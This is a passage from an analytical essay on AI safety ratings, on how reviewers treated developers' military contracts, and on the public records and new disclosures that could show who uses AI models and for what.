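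Some of OpenAI's long list must come from its size. ChatGPT has far more users than Mistral's chatbot, so it will turn up in more crimes even if it is no more dangerous per conversation, and the evidence file doesn't adjust for that. Mistral was the victim in its entry, which concerns hackers who stole 450 repositories of its code and training data. Google's entry includes the Character.AI lawsuits, although Character.AI is a separate company. For Meta, a reviewer cited the New Mexico verdict, which was about its social platforms.

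The first incident on Anthropic's list is an espionage campaign from September 2025. By the company's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to attack about thirty targets and got into a few of them. Anthropic banned the accounts, alerted the victims and published a report, though critics wanted more technical detail. We know about this case largely because Anthropic disclosed it, so a reviewer who only counted incidents would reward companies that don't disclose theirs.

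The other item on Anthropic's list is the school strike in Minab, which also appears under military use. No other company's list of incidents includes a military item. A reviewer who counted the strike in both places would have let one unproven allegation affect two of the nine indicators.

### Why only Anthropic's military work drew comment

The Future of Life Institute says the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. They criticised its "questionable military engagements", including the reported link to Minab, but credited it with "good hard red lines" on matters such as domestic surveillance. Anthropic is also the only company the institute advised to strengthen its safeguards for military use. The recommendations for xAI, which has no published limits of its own, concern a safety team and dangerous-capability tests, and those for Mistral don't mention military use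 either.

The reviewers may have had a good reason, since the institute intends Current Harms to cover outcomes, and Anthropic was the only one of the nine that its evidence linked to a particular strike. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's evidence-gathering, made a related criticism in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). She said that Anthropic's limits concern types of use rather than results, so if Claude had made a mistake in choosing the target, "it's not against the red lines". This criticism is fair, but it also applies to OpenAI, whose red lines would allow a model to help a human choose the wrong target.

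Publicity probably also played a part. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was in the news for months, so the reviewers had plenty to comment on. Raters, like boycotters, may be harder on a company that argues about its limits in public than on a quieter supplier such as Google.

If two developers have identical records and contracts, but a reviewer considers the contracts for only one of them, their scores will differ and readers will assume that one company is safer. Readers can't correct for this in the Index, because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and military use has no separate grade. Anthropic received the best grade in Current Harms, and we don't know whether it would have scored higher without the criticism.

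Uneven treatment is also hard to spot among the companies with the lowest grades. xAI and Mistral both got an F for Current Harms, so their military work could hardly have lowered their grades further. The reviewers mainly criticised xAI for Grok's sexualised images and Mistral for poor benchmark results.

Military contracts affected Google's assessment differently. Under Governance and Accountability, the reviewers mentioned "retaliation complaints and employee dissent over military contracts" when they found that Google DeepMind's whistleblowing record didn't match its policy. It is reasonable to grade how a company treats staff who object. But similar contracts counted against Anthropic as a harm and came up for Google as a staff matter, and a reader of the summary table wouldn't see either.

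The institute could fix most of this with little effort by asking each reviewer to mark the military indicator for all nine companies, in writing, before giving any grade for the domain.

### How much one indicator can change the total

If the indicators within a domain counted equally, military use would make up 1/54 of a company's score, because it would be one ninth of Current Harms, which is one sixth of the total. Dropping from an A to an F on it would lower the score by 4.0 ÷ 54, or about 0.07 points, while Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. A change in one company's mark could reorder only Z.ai and Alibaba, which are 0.01 apart.

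The reviewers were free to give the indicator more weight. If all of them had made it half of the Current Harms domain, the same drop would lower a company's overall score by 0.33. That is less than Anthropic's lead, but enough to put OpenAI behind Google DeepMind, which trails OpenAI by 0.27. Anthropic would lose first place through such a drop only if the indicator made up more than about 57% of the domain.

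An indicator's weight also depends on how many others share its domain. Under equal weighting, each of the four indicators in Safety Frameworks, such as a company's published account of how it analyses risk, would make up 1/24 of the total. That is more than twice the share given to all of a company's military work. The institute probably never chose that ratio, which follows from sorting 37 indicators into six domains of different sizes and then weighting the domains equally.

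The overall grade therefore gives readers almost no information about military work. A developer could go from refusing all defence contracts to supplying targeting software and quite possibly keep the same grade. Yet the overall grade is the part of the Index that news reports tend to repeat, as Axios and Krishan both did.

A military customer could affect the score indirectly, through the benchmarks. One benchmark, AIR-Bench, measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse, and its "societal risks" category includes surveillance. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.94 in that category, and Mistral Large 3 scored 0.27. A developer that made its public model more compliant for a military customer would lose marks here, whatever the reviewers thought of the contract. But the benchmarks test only public models, so they would not cover a special version made for a defence ministry.

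### Do better frameworks go with fewer harms?

The Index seems to offer a way to test whether companies that behave well in one area also behave well in another. If we convert the letter grades to points, the grades for Current Harms and Safety Frameworks have a correlation of 0.70 across the nine companies. Someone could read that as evidence that a company careful in one area is careful in every area.

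Nine companies are too few to support this reading, since a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9 would fit the observed one. The observed correlation also depends heavily on the top three companies, and among the other six it is only about 0.12. Z.ai and Alibaba have published no safety framework, yet they got better grades for Current Harms than Meta and xAI, which have each published one.

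The same panel also graded both domains. The institute gave each reviewer the full evidence file, so someone grading frameworks could already have read about Grok's images or the Minab strike. The rater effect, which economists have measured in ESG ratings, could produce a correlation like this even if the two kinds of conduct were unrelated. Sorting the evidence by domain instead of by company reduces this risk somewhat, but less than using separate reviewers would.

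Money and experience could also explain the grades. When Krishan asked about the pattern, Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, wondered whether the top three did well because they were American or because they were the richest and had been at it longest. He declined to guess. The five companies that answered the institute's survey also have the five highest overall scores. They may be more conscientious, or they may just have staff to answer surveys.

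Even a reliable correlation would be weak evidence about contracts. Seven of the nine indicators in Current Harms concern benchmarks, privacy, watermarks and protecting safeguards during fine-tuning (further training by customers). The grades mostly compare how a company's models behave with how well it documents its plans, and neither shows whether a company with military customers is more likely to mislead the public. A better study would use two panels that never saw each other's evidence and would follow the companies for several years.

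### What other ratings count

Rating disclosure instead of conduct avoids some of these difficulties. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, contacted 23 developers and scored 13 of them out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, although the questions had changed. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14.

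A transparency rating can be neutral about military contracts, giving a company credit for explaining how governments use its model whether or not the reader approves of that use. Companies currently earn little of this credit, because the use and impact of their models after release is among the subjects they disclose least about, along with training data and computing power.

Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) were consistently more transparent than those selling to consumers or to both, possibly because business buyers insist on documentation before they sign. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports also scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to collect the information, as Anthropic, Mistral and xAI did. So a low score can mean that a company withholds information or that it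 didn't write its own report.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rates only the safety frameworks that companies publish. It looks at how each company identifies, analyses, reduces and assigns responsibility for risks. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own Safety Frameworks domain, though its reviewers do their own grading. If the two ratings agree about a company, that is partly because they are based on the same evidence.

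A rating of safety frameworks also misses whatever the frameworks leave out. Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework* covers large-scale harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. The risks it lists are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and sabotage or loss of control. A mistaken air strike can kill more than 50 people, but a customer's targeting error isn't on the list. A developer could get full marks for such a framework without anyone asking which armies use its models.

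Ranking Digital Rights covers more of a company's business. It scores technology companies on how well they protect their users' privacy and freedom of expression, and it examines individual services as well as the company as a whole, so readers can see when a company protects people in one product and neglects them in another. But its focus on users can leave out the people whom an army or police force watches with a company's software, because they often do not use anything the company sells.

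### Should military work have its own score?

There is a good case for taking military work out of the safety score, because people can agree on every fact about a contract and still disagree about whether it is good. One reviewer might think European armies need AI to deter an attack and give Mistral an A for supplying them. Another might oppose all military AI and give Mistral an F. The average would be a C, which matches neither reviewer's view and gives readers no information about Mistral's models.

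The evidence on military work is also worse than for the other indicators, since much of it is classified or disputed. The law sometimes leaves out military work too. The EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, so a buyer who uses a rating to judge whether a developer is ready for the Act doesn't need a score for military work. But the exclusion is also a reason to rate that work, because outside scrutiny is more valuable where regulators have no power to look.

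Leaving the subject out altogether would mislead people in a different way. Krishan sees a contradiction in the Index's top-ranked company also facing questions about a bombed school. These facts conflict only if the grade covers the whole company's conduct. A developer can test its models more thoroughly than any rival and still sell them to an army that uses them badly. But newspapers report the top-ranked company as the safest, and few of their readers will check what the ranking covers.

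A separate score, printed beside the safety score, would deal with both problems. Good test results couldn't make up for a bad contract, or the other way round, and readers who don't care about military work could ignore it. The scoring panel would need people who know the laws of war and how armies buy software. It would lack the information to fill in many entries, and should leave those blank instead of guessing.

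The score could avoid the moral dispute by asking every company the same narrow questions: whether its military contracts match its public policy, whether it can tell when a customer breaks the rules, and what it did after a report of serious harm. Mistral would probably do well on matching contracts to policy, because it promises so little, and poorly on knowing what its customers do. Anthropic would get credit for holding to its red lines under threat, but it has shown in court that it can't see the Pentagon's prompts. OpenAI runs its models in its own cloud, so it might do better at detecting violations if its controls work as it describes. The score could also list how much each company sells to armies, without grading it, and let readers judge.

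There is a stronger case for keeping consumer product incidents in the safety score, because a public chatbot's failure is evidence about the same safeguards the company describes in its test reports. The score would be better if the institute left out incidents in which the company was the victim, adjusted for the number of users, and gave credit for incidents a company reported itself.

Some military evidence belongs in the safety score too. If a contract or court filing proves that a developer's public statement about its model was false, reviewers should lower the developer's score just as they would if the proof had come from a hospital.

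## What can outsiders already find out about a developer's customers?

A rater who wants to check a developer's public statements against a contract or filing has to search records such as the accounts companies publish for investors and the spending data governments publish for taxpayers. Several of these records reveal something about a developer's portfolio, but none was designed to show who uses an AI model and for what.

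### Prospectuses and annual accounts

SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, filed in May to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic did the same in October. In the United States, a company that does this must publish a prospectus, and investors who buy the shares can sue over material errors in it. Developers therefore have more reason to be careful in a prospectus than in a blog post.

Customers who broke Anthropic's policies or terms of service accounted for 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Revenue in that period was about $33.2 billion, so these customers paid Anthropic roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Even the lower figure is more than eight times the ceiling of Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract. Some outside experts think much of the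 money came from distillation, in which a rival queries a model a huge number of times and trains its own model on the answers.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) adds that Anthropic didn't identify these customers. The estimate covers what they paid before Anthropic restricted or closed their accounts, and it may change as the company gets better at spotting violations. Publishing the figure counts in favour of Anthropic's honesty, because few companies volunteer that a billion dollars or more came from customers who broke their rules. But a single percentage doesn't distinguish a rival copying the model from a customer designing weapons. It presumably also leaves out violations Anthropic can't see, including any by military customers whose prompts it can't read.

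Other figures group customers by how they pay and how much they spend. About $13.1 billion of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic earned in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In the year to September, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000, including over 1,900 that spent more than $1 million and about 250 that spent more than $10 million (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). These categories help an investor judge how steady the income is, but they don't distinguish an intelligence agency from an insurance company that spends the same amount.

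An American accounting rule requires a public company to disclose how much revenue it gets from any customer that provides 10% or more of its total, though it doesn't have to name the customer. The rule counts the whole US federal government as one customer, so sales to the army and the navy are added together.

The rule was informative about Anthropic for a short time. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the prospectus in which two unnamed customers each provided 12% of revenue in 2025. Some investors guessed that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but nobody outside could confirm it. Since then, Anthropic has grown so fast that no customer passed 10% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's investment research profile *Anthropic*, although the five largest together provided about a quarter of revenue. To reach the threshold over those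 months, the federal government would have had to spend $3.3 billion, more than 16 times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract. The threshold is higher still for Google, because its parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025. The rule can show whether a company depends on one buyer, but a large developer can do a great deal of military work without that work reaching 10% of revenue.

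US government agencies provided a fifth of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). That share, roughly $3.7 billion, covers rockets and satellites as well as AI, so readers can't tell from it how much of xAI's own income comes from the government. Grok's Pentagon contract would make up only about 5% of the $3.7 billion, even if the military had spent the full $200 million ceiling in one year.

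The accounts are more useful for understanding xAI's incentives. SpaceX's AI unit, which contains xAI and the social network X, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists an operating loss for the unit of almost $2.5 billion in the same quarter, about three times its revenue. xAI therefore relies on money from the rest of the group or from investors, and the rest of the group relies heavily on the government, so the Pentagon probably has much more influence over xAI than the Grok contract alone would suggest. But the government also depends on SpaceX, which launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main US programme for national security satellites in 2025. The Pentagon would therefore find it much harder to punish SpaceX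 than it did to punish Anthropic.

Anthropic's accounts also show commercial pressures that make it hard to delay a model. Rijo reports that its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, total about $895 billion. Many of its customers, by contrast, can cut their use or leave at short notice. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of the year came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, suppliers and competitors. It also rents computers from SpaceX, which owns xAI, and its payments could reach $3.1 billion a month.

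Prospectuses must also list the main risks to the business. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, found unusually frank disclosures about Grok's legal and regulatory problems in SpaceX's list. Anthropic warned in its list that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay buying, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate this harm when it sued the government but to play it down when it wanted to sell shares, so its warning to investors makes its warning to the court somewhat more believable.

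In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a risk factor in its amended prospectus of 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Its models may have improved in between. But anyone who follows a developer's safety claims should also read what it tells investors about the same subject, because investors and readers of safety reports penalise different mistakes.

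Neither the accounting rule nor securities law requires a developer to disclose what its contracts let customers do or which sales it has turned down. Companies must file certain important contracts with the prospectus, but an ordinary sales contract qualifies only if the business substantially depends on it. A $200 million contract is far too small to qualify at a company with Anthropic's revenue. A developer that hasn't sold shares to the public, such as Mistral, publishes nothing comparable.

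### Government spending records

The US government lists its contracts on two public websites, USAspending.gov and SAM.gov. A typical record includes the supplier, the agency, a line or two describing the purchase, the money committed so far, and the most the agency could spend. The last two figures can differ greatly. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award of up to $200 million in June 2025, it had committed only about $2 million.

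The 2025 awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are "other transaction" agreements, which let the military buy prototypes outside most of the normal purchasing rules. Congress created the exception to attract companies that wouldn't accept the usual paperwork, including several AI developers. The agreements still appear in the spending data, but with fewer of the documents that accompany an ordinary purchase, such as the public notice inviting bids. Some go to a consortium of companies, and the record may then name only the firm that manages it. For five years, the law also protects proposals and business plans that companies submit in confidence from freedom-of-information requests.

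Sales through resellers are harder to trace. When an agency uses Claude through Palantir or Amazon, the record names Palantir or Amazon rather than Anthropic. Contractors have to report many of their subcontracts, but not supply agreements that serve several contracts at once, the kind a software company would normally use to license a model. Civilian agencies also publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, which sometimes help. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory included a Palantir tool that summarises tips from the public for immigration officers, but the entry mentioned only "commercially available" language models without identifying the companies that made them.

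Prices can mislead too. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, and Google and xAI charged less. An agency could give a chatbot to thousands of staff in a deal too small to appear in the spending data. Someone comparing developers by dollar amounts would miss what may be their widest use in government.

Public records omit classified contracts if the record itself would contain classified information, and they show other military contracts only after a 90-day delay. The inventories also leave out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an adversary could learn a lot from a list of which commands had bought which tools. But because of these gaps, an empty search result is no evidence that a developer has no military customers.

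Police use of AI is hard to track in the United States because thousands of forces buy their own software and no national database collects their contracts. Someone who wants to know whether police use Grok has to ask each department or state under its own public-records law. EU governments advertise large public contracts in a shared online journal, but EU treaties let a country withhold information that it considers essential to its security. Mistral's work for the French armed forces can therefore be as hard to trace as OpenAI's work for the Pentagon.

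### Freedom-of-information requests

People who want a contract's terms, and not just its price, can ask the agency for a copy. In the United States an agency normally has 20 working days to answer, but long delays are common and requesters often have to sue. The Pentagon signed its contracts with the four developers in July 2025. Large parts of them first became public in September 2026, after The Intercept sued with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit law group. By then the Pentagon and the developers had amended the contracts, Anthropic was no longer a supplier, and OpenAI's models were on classified networks.

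The government blacked out large parts of the more than 400 pages it released, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Before an agency releases a company's confidential information, it normally gives the company a chance to object. A developer can't release what the government has classified, but it can usually drop its own objection to releasing its commercial terms. Outsiders don't know how much of the blacked-out text any of the four developers asked the Pentagon to withhold. A developer that wants people to trust its red lines could say publicly that it has objected to nothing. When The Intercept asked about the contracts, Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment.

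The great advantage of this route over the others is that it can produce the actual clauses, as it did for OpenAI. But it works only for government customers, and the intelligence agencies can refuse even to search some of their operational files. A contract also doesn't show whether the two sides kept to it. Even the text can be uncertain, because the Pentagon has insisted that two of the OpenAI documents it released were only drafts.

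### What AI laws require developers to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is probably the most relevant AI law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report describing the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on its use. That phrase covers a usage policy that applies to everyone, but not looser terms written into one customer's contract. In early 2026, a company could have published a ban on targeting and complied fully with the law while a government customer worked under different rules.

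California's SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their own frameworks. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size, although the damage to a developer's reputation from being found to have lied would be much greater. The ban doesn't cover what a developer tells the public about its customers or its red lines. "Catastrophic risk" includes events such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people, but excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. The exclusion makes legal sense because a state has little power over how the US military fights, but it means that frameworks under SB 53 don't have to discuss mistaken air strikes.

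It's unclear how SB 53 treats a model for government customers only. The law requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model and makes it available to someone else. A version trained to refuse less for intelligence agencies might qualify, but a developer could argue that the change was too small. The developer could also redact parts of the report to protect national security or trade secrets, as long as it described what it had removed and why.

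New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's approach, so it also depends on frameworks and incident reports, and neither state requires developers to list their customers. New York's deadline for reporting most serious incidents is shorter, at 72 hours. The act will also set up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers, and this office might obtain more information than the public sees.

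The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare detailed documentation, including the acceptable-use policy, but mostly for regulators and for companies that build on the models. The public gets a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, since EU countries regard national security as their own responsibility. It still covers a system that a company sells to both an army and hospitals, and police work doesn't automatically count as national security. Police forces will have to register many high-risk systems, but in a part of the EU database that only the authorities can see.

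### European sustainability reports

Some large companies in the EU also have to publish sustainability reports, which must state their revenue from "controversial weapons". The reporting standards define these as anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons. The EU's advisers kept this requirement in the simplified standards they drafted in late 2025, because investment funds use the information to screen companies.

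Every AI developer could probably enter zero in the controversial weapons field truthfully, because the list follows international treaties and no treaty bans targeting software or autonomous weapons. Even a developer that supplied the software for a fleet of armed drones would enter zero. Following treaties is a sensible way to define a product screen, because everyone can agree on what a cluster bomb is. But a reader who saw "controversial weapons: none" in a developer's report might conclude that the developer does no weapons work.

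Since the EU simplified its reporting rules, they apply only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual revenue. American groups with enough business in Europe come under a separate rule that starts with the 2028 financial year. A smaller European developer could sell mainly to armies without having to report.

### What Microsoft learned from the press

All these sources depend on what the company or its customer knows and is willing to write down. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a huge volume of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had been storing or processing data for it.

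In May 2025 Microsoft announced that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. It also said it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired a law firm to carry out a second review. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that this review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that the company had switched off some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

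The two reviews asked different questions, so the second didn't prove the first wrong. Still, people who felt reassured in May had reason to feel misled in September, even if nobody at Microsoft had lied. A company can honestly report that it found no misuse when it had no way of finding any, so such a report is much more useful if it also explains where the company looked.

Microsoft didn't read the customer's files in the second review because it promises all its customers privacy. That promise is a good one, since some customers, such as hospitals, store patient records in the cloud. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's business records, such as its accounts and internal messages, and confirmed that the ministry had used Microsoft's storage in the Netherlands and its AI services. So the company already held some of the relevant evidence, but it needed the press to tell it what to look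 for.

AI developers that run models in their own cloud could make the same kind of check, because they know which customers use which models and how heavily, even when they can't read the prompts. Anthropic can't do this for models it has delivered to the Pentagon's networks, where it depends on the customer to report problems.

The table matches the questions a careful outsider might ask with the best regular source for each.

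| Question about a developer's portfolio | Best source | What it reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does one government provide at least a tenth of revenue? | Accounts of public companies | The total, without a split by agency or product |
| Which US agencies pay the developer directly? | Spending databases | Most unclassified deals, with little about their terms |
| Which agencies use its models through a reseller? | AI inventories of civilian agencies | Some uses, often without the model's maker |
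| What does a government contract allow? | Freedom-of-information requests and court cases | Some clauses, usually late and redacted |
| Which rules apply to ordinary customers? | Usage policies and SB 53 reports | The general rules, without exceptions for particular customers |
| How much revenue comes from customers who break the rules? | Anthropic's prospectus | One overall figure for one company |
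| How much revenue comes from weapons that treaties ban? | European sustainability reports | A figure for large companies only |
| How much revenue comes from armies, police and intelligence agencies together? | None | – |
| Which customers have had safeguards removed? | None | – |
| Which sales has the developer refused? | None | – |
| What do classified customers do with the models? | None | – |

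## What could portfolio-level disclosure look like?

A developer could answer most of the questions that public records leave open, because it knows who pays it and what it has agreed to. Portfolio-level disclosure means reporting this regularly for the whole business, as well as describing each new model. For example, every developer could report the same eight items once a year. The table lists each item, the question about trust it would help settle, and the closest thing that companies or researchers already publish.

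| What the developer reports | Question about trust | Closest precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of revenue from defence, intelligence, policing, other government, consumers and business | Which customers can it least afford to refuse? | Tables of arms makers' revenue |
| Contracts above a set size, with their purpose | What do these customers want the models for? | Government spending databases |
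| Usage rules for each customer group, with every exception | Do the public rules bind this customer? | None |
| Separately trained models that refuse more or less | Do the published test results describe the model this customer gets? | System cards |
| What the developer can and cannot monitor | Would it know if a customer broke the rules? | None |
| Refused requests and ended contracts | Does it enforce its limits when that costs money? | Reports on government requests for user data |
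| Incidents for each product line | Do the safeguards work after release? | Incident reports under state laws |
| Changes to published commitments, with reasons | How long do its promises last? | Version histories of usage policies |

### Revenue and contracts

The developer should sort revenue by who uses the model, not by who pays for it. Otherwise, a sale to the army through Palantir would count as a business sale. The developer also needs a category for revenue whose final user it doesn't know, which could be large for a company like Anthropic that sells heavily through other companies' online marketplaces.

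The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has long published a yearly table of the 100 largest arms companies, listing each one's arms revenue and the share of its total revenue that comes from arms. The table shows that Lockheed Martin depends on military sales far more than Boeing does. SIPRI estimates many of the figures because companies don't report them separately. Estimating works tolerably for a missile maker, but outsiders have almost no information about how much of a chatbot's revenue comes from armies.

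Developers will object that rivals would learn where their growth comes from. Reporting shares of revenue in bands, such as under 1% and 1 to 5%, would limit what rivals learn, and publicly traded companies already publish revenue for each main part of their business. But the lowest band would hide nearly everything of interest about the largest developers. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million ceiling of Anthropic's contract in the first nine months of 2026, that would have been 0.6% of the company's revenue. So the report also needs a band in dollars.

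The report should include any contract that exceeds a set sum, perhaps $10 million a year, or a set number of users, perhaps 10,000. The user threshold is meant to catch the $1 deals with federal agencies. Developers should choose each contract's purpose from a fixed list that separates office work from intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations, choosing targets and controlling weapons. If they can describe the purpose in their own words, they could use "decision support" for both staff scheduling and a bombing campaign.

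A bank may not want its competitors to know which AI it uses or what it pays, and that seems fair. The developer could list the contract by industry without naming the bank. Government customers have a weaker claim to commercial privacy because taxpayers fund their contracts. Commercial privacy is therefore a good reason to withhold the names and prices of private customers, but not to withhold totals.

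The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) already call for companies to find out how their business might harm people, act on what they find, and publish enough for outsiders to judge the response. But when the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark scored about 200 large companies in 2020, nearly half got no points for this kind of due diligence. Other companies do the work but publish little of it. Meta, for example, commissioned an outside assessment of its effect on human rights in India, but in 2022 it released only a short summary, which frustrated rights groups. Under a general duty to communicate, companies can choose what to disclose. A fixed list of questions would at least make missing answers visible.

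### Rules, special models and monitoring

Most customers' entries on usage rules would take one line. Anthropic's data agreement for schools, for example, binds them to its general usage policy. An intelligence agency's entry would be longer, listing which prohibition the developer lifted, when, for what purpose, who approved it and what safeguard replaced it. A developer with thousands of large customers could group identical exceptions. Disclosing these exceptions seems to pose little security risk, since Anthropic itself announced in 2024 that some agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis.

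Developers already publish a system card with most major models, describing how they tested the model and what they found. Wan and colleagues found that developers test their main models extensively but often give too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen. Cards can also come late, as when Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March 2025.

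A version trained for one customer could have a much shorter card. The developer would put the same prompts to the public model and the customer's version, keep the prompts secret, and publish how often each model refused, by topic. Suppose the public model refused 80% of borderline questions about pathogens and a health agency's version refused 10%. Most readers would see a sensible reason for that gap, but the same gap on questions about tracking protesters would be alarming. Developers that let customers download their models can't provide these figures, because a customer can retrain a downloaded model without telling anyone, so they should report that they don't know.

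The monitoring field is probably the most useful of the eight for the effort it takes. For each way of delivering a model, the developer would state whether it can read prompts, see how heavily the customer uses the model, receive automatic warnings and switch the model off. It would also explain how it expects to hear about a violation. Writing this takes almost no effort and reveals nothing about any mission. Anthropic's answer for the Pentagon became public only because the company needed it to win a lawsuit.

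A customer that runs the model on its own network already knows whether the developer can monitor its use, so disclosing that nobody does is unlikely to invite abuse. Disclosure is riskier for public products, where describing the exact triggers for a warning would help people avoid them. Developers of those products can report that they have automatic warnings without publishing the triggers.

### Refusals, incidents and changed promises

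Google began publishing figures on government requests for its users' data in 2010, and many technology companies followed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A typical report gives the number of requests from each country and how often the company handed over any data. Readers can compare how the company treats different governments, but they can't tell whether it refused the requests that mattered most. The reports can also lapse. Twitter, now called X and part of the same group as xAI, published no full report for almost two years after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022.

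A report on refused business could follow the same format, counting how many customers asked in writing for an exception, how many got one, and how many contracts ended over the usage rules. Counting only written requests would stop a company padding its total with enquiries from people who were not serious buyers. The report should also give the approximate value of each refused contract, because turning down a large contract is better evidence of conviction than turning down ten small ones.

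The developer should give the number of users beside each incident count, since a product with 30 serious incidents among 900 million users has one-ninth the incident rate of a product with three among 10 million. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a system for reporting harms after release, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent all of them. They thought existing regulators could deal with many of the problems the system uncovered. The developer should also record who found each incident, since a company that finds its own failures has better monitoring than one that learns of them from the press.

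This field carries the most serious legal risk. An accurate report makes a claim of deception harder to prove, so the jury verdict holding Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety is not a reason for companies to say as little as possible. But in a lawsuit over someone's death, a company's own incident report could help show that it knew about the danger. American aviation has a partial answer. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and the regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations. A law could similarly stop courts from treating a prompt incident report as an admission of fault, while leaving the underlying facts available to the victims. Without such a law, the legal objection to disclosure still holds for incidents already in dispute.

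When the developer changes a promise, it would publish the old wording beside the new, with the date and the reason. Lawyers will make some of the reasons bland, but a reader could still check the dates against the list of contracts and see whether the developer removed a limit shortly before or after a customer wanted it removed.

### Classified work

Classified contracts need a different arrangement. Everyone would see the totals, which could combine classified and unclassified defence work in one figure. The developer would also publish a short statement that classified work exists, including whether it trained separate models for that work, whether it can observe their use, and whether its red lines are in the contracts. Only a cleared auditor or a committee of the legislature would see the contracts, the exceptions and the details of any special model.

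The United States has tried something like this with secret orders for user data. Companies once could not publish how many national security orders they received. After Google, Microsoft and others asked the surveillance court for permission, the government agreed in 2014 to let them publish the numbers in bands, and Congress wrote that system into law in 2015. A company may report, for instance, that it received between 0 and 499 orders in six months. Twitter sued for the right to give exact numbers and lost. The government evidently considers public totals acceptable. But a band that starts at zero doesn't show whether a company received any orders, so a report on AI contracts should separate "none" from "some" wherever the law allows.

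The leading American suppliers are already publicly known to do classified work. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). A company could confirm this in its own report without revealing anything new to an adversary.

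The stronger security objection is that a foreign intelligence service might compare several years of reports and work out when a programme began or which supplier was worth hacking. Publishing a year late and in broad ranges would reduce that risk but not remove it. Security does justify withholding the content of classified contracts, and the existence of the rare contract that is secret altogether, but it does not justify hiding whether a developer can see how its model is used.

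Companies might also use secrecy to hide things that are only embarrassing. Each blank should carry a note of who withheld the answer and why, so that a developer could not blame the Pentagon for its own lawyers' decision. The confidential reader could check those notes.

Choosing that reader is harder. A private auditor needs a security clearance from the government, which in this case is also the customer. A legislative committee doesn't depend on the defence ministry in the same way, but few of its members will know how to interpret a refusal rate, so it would need technical staff. Some companies also have internal bodies that could read the full version. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust of financially disinterested trustees with expertise in subjects including AI safety and national security. The trust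 can generally elect a majority of the board. Trustees with clearances would be sensible readers, but they are part of the company's governance and can't replace an outside reader.

### Who could check the answers

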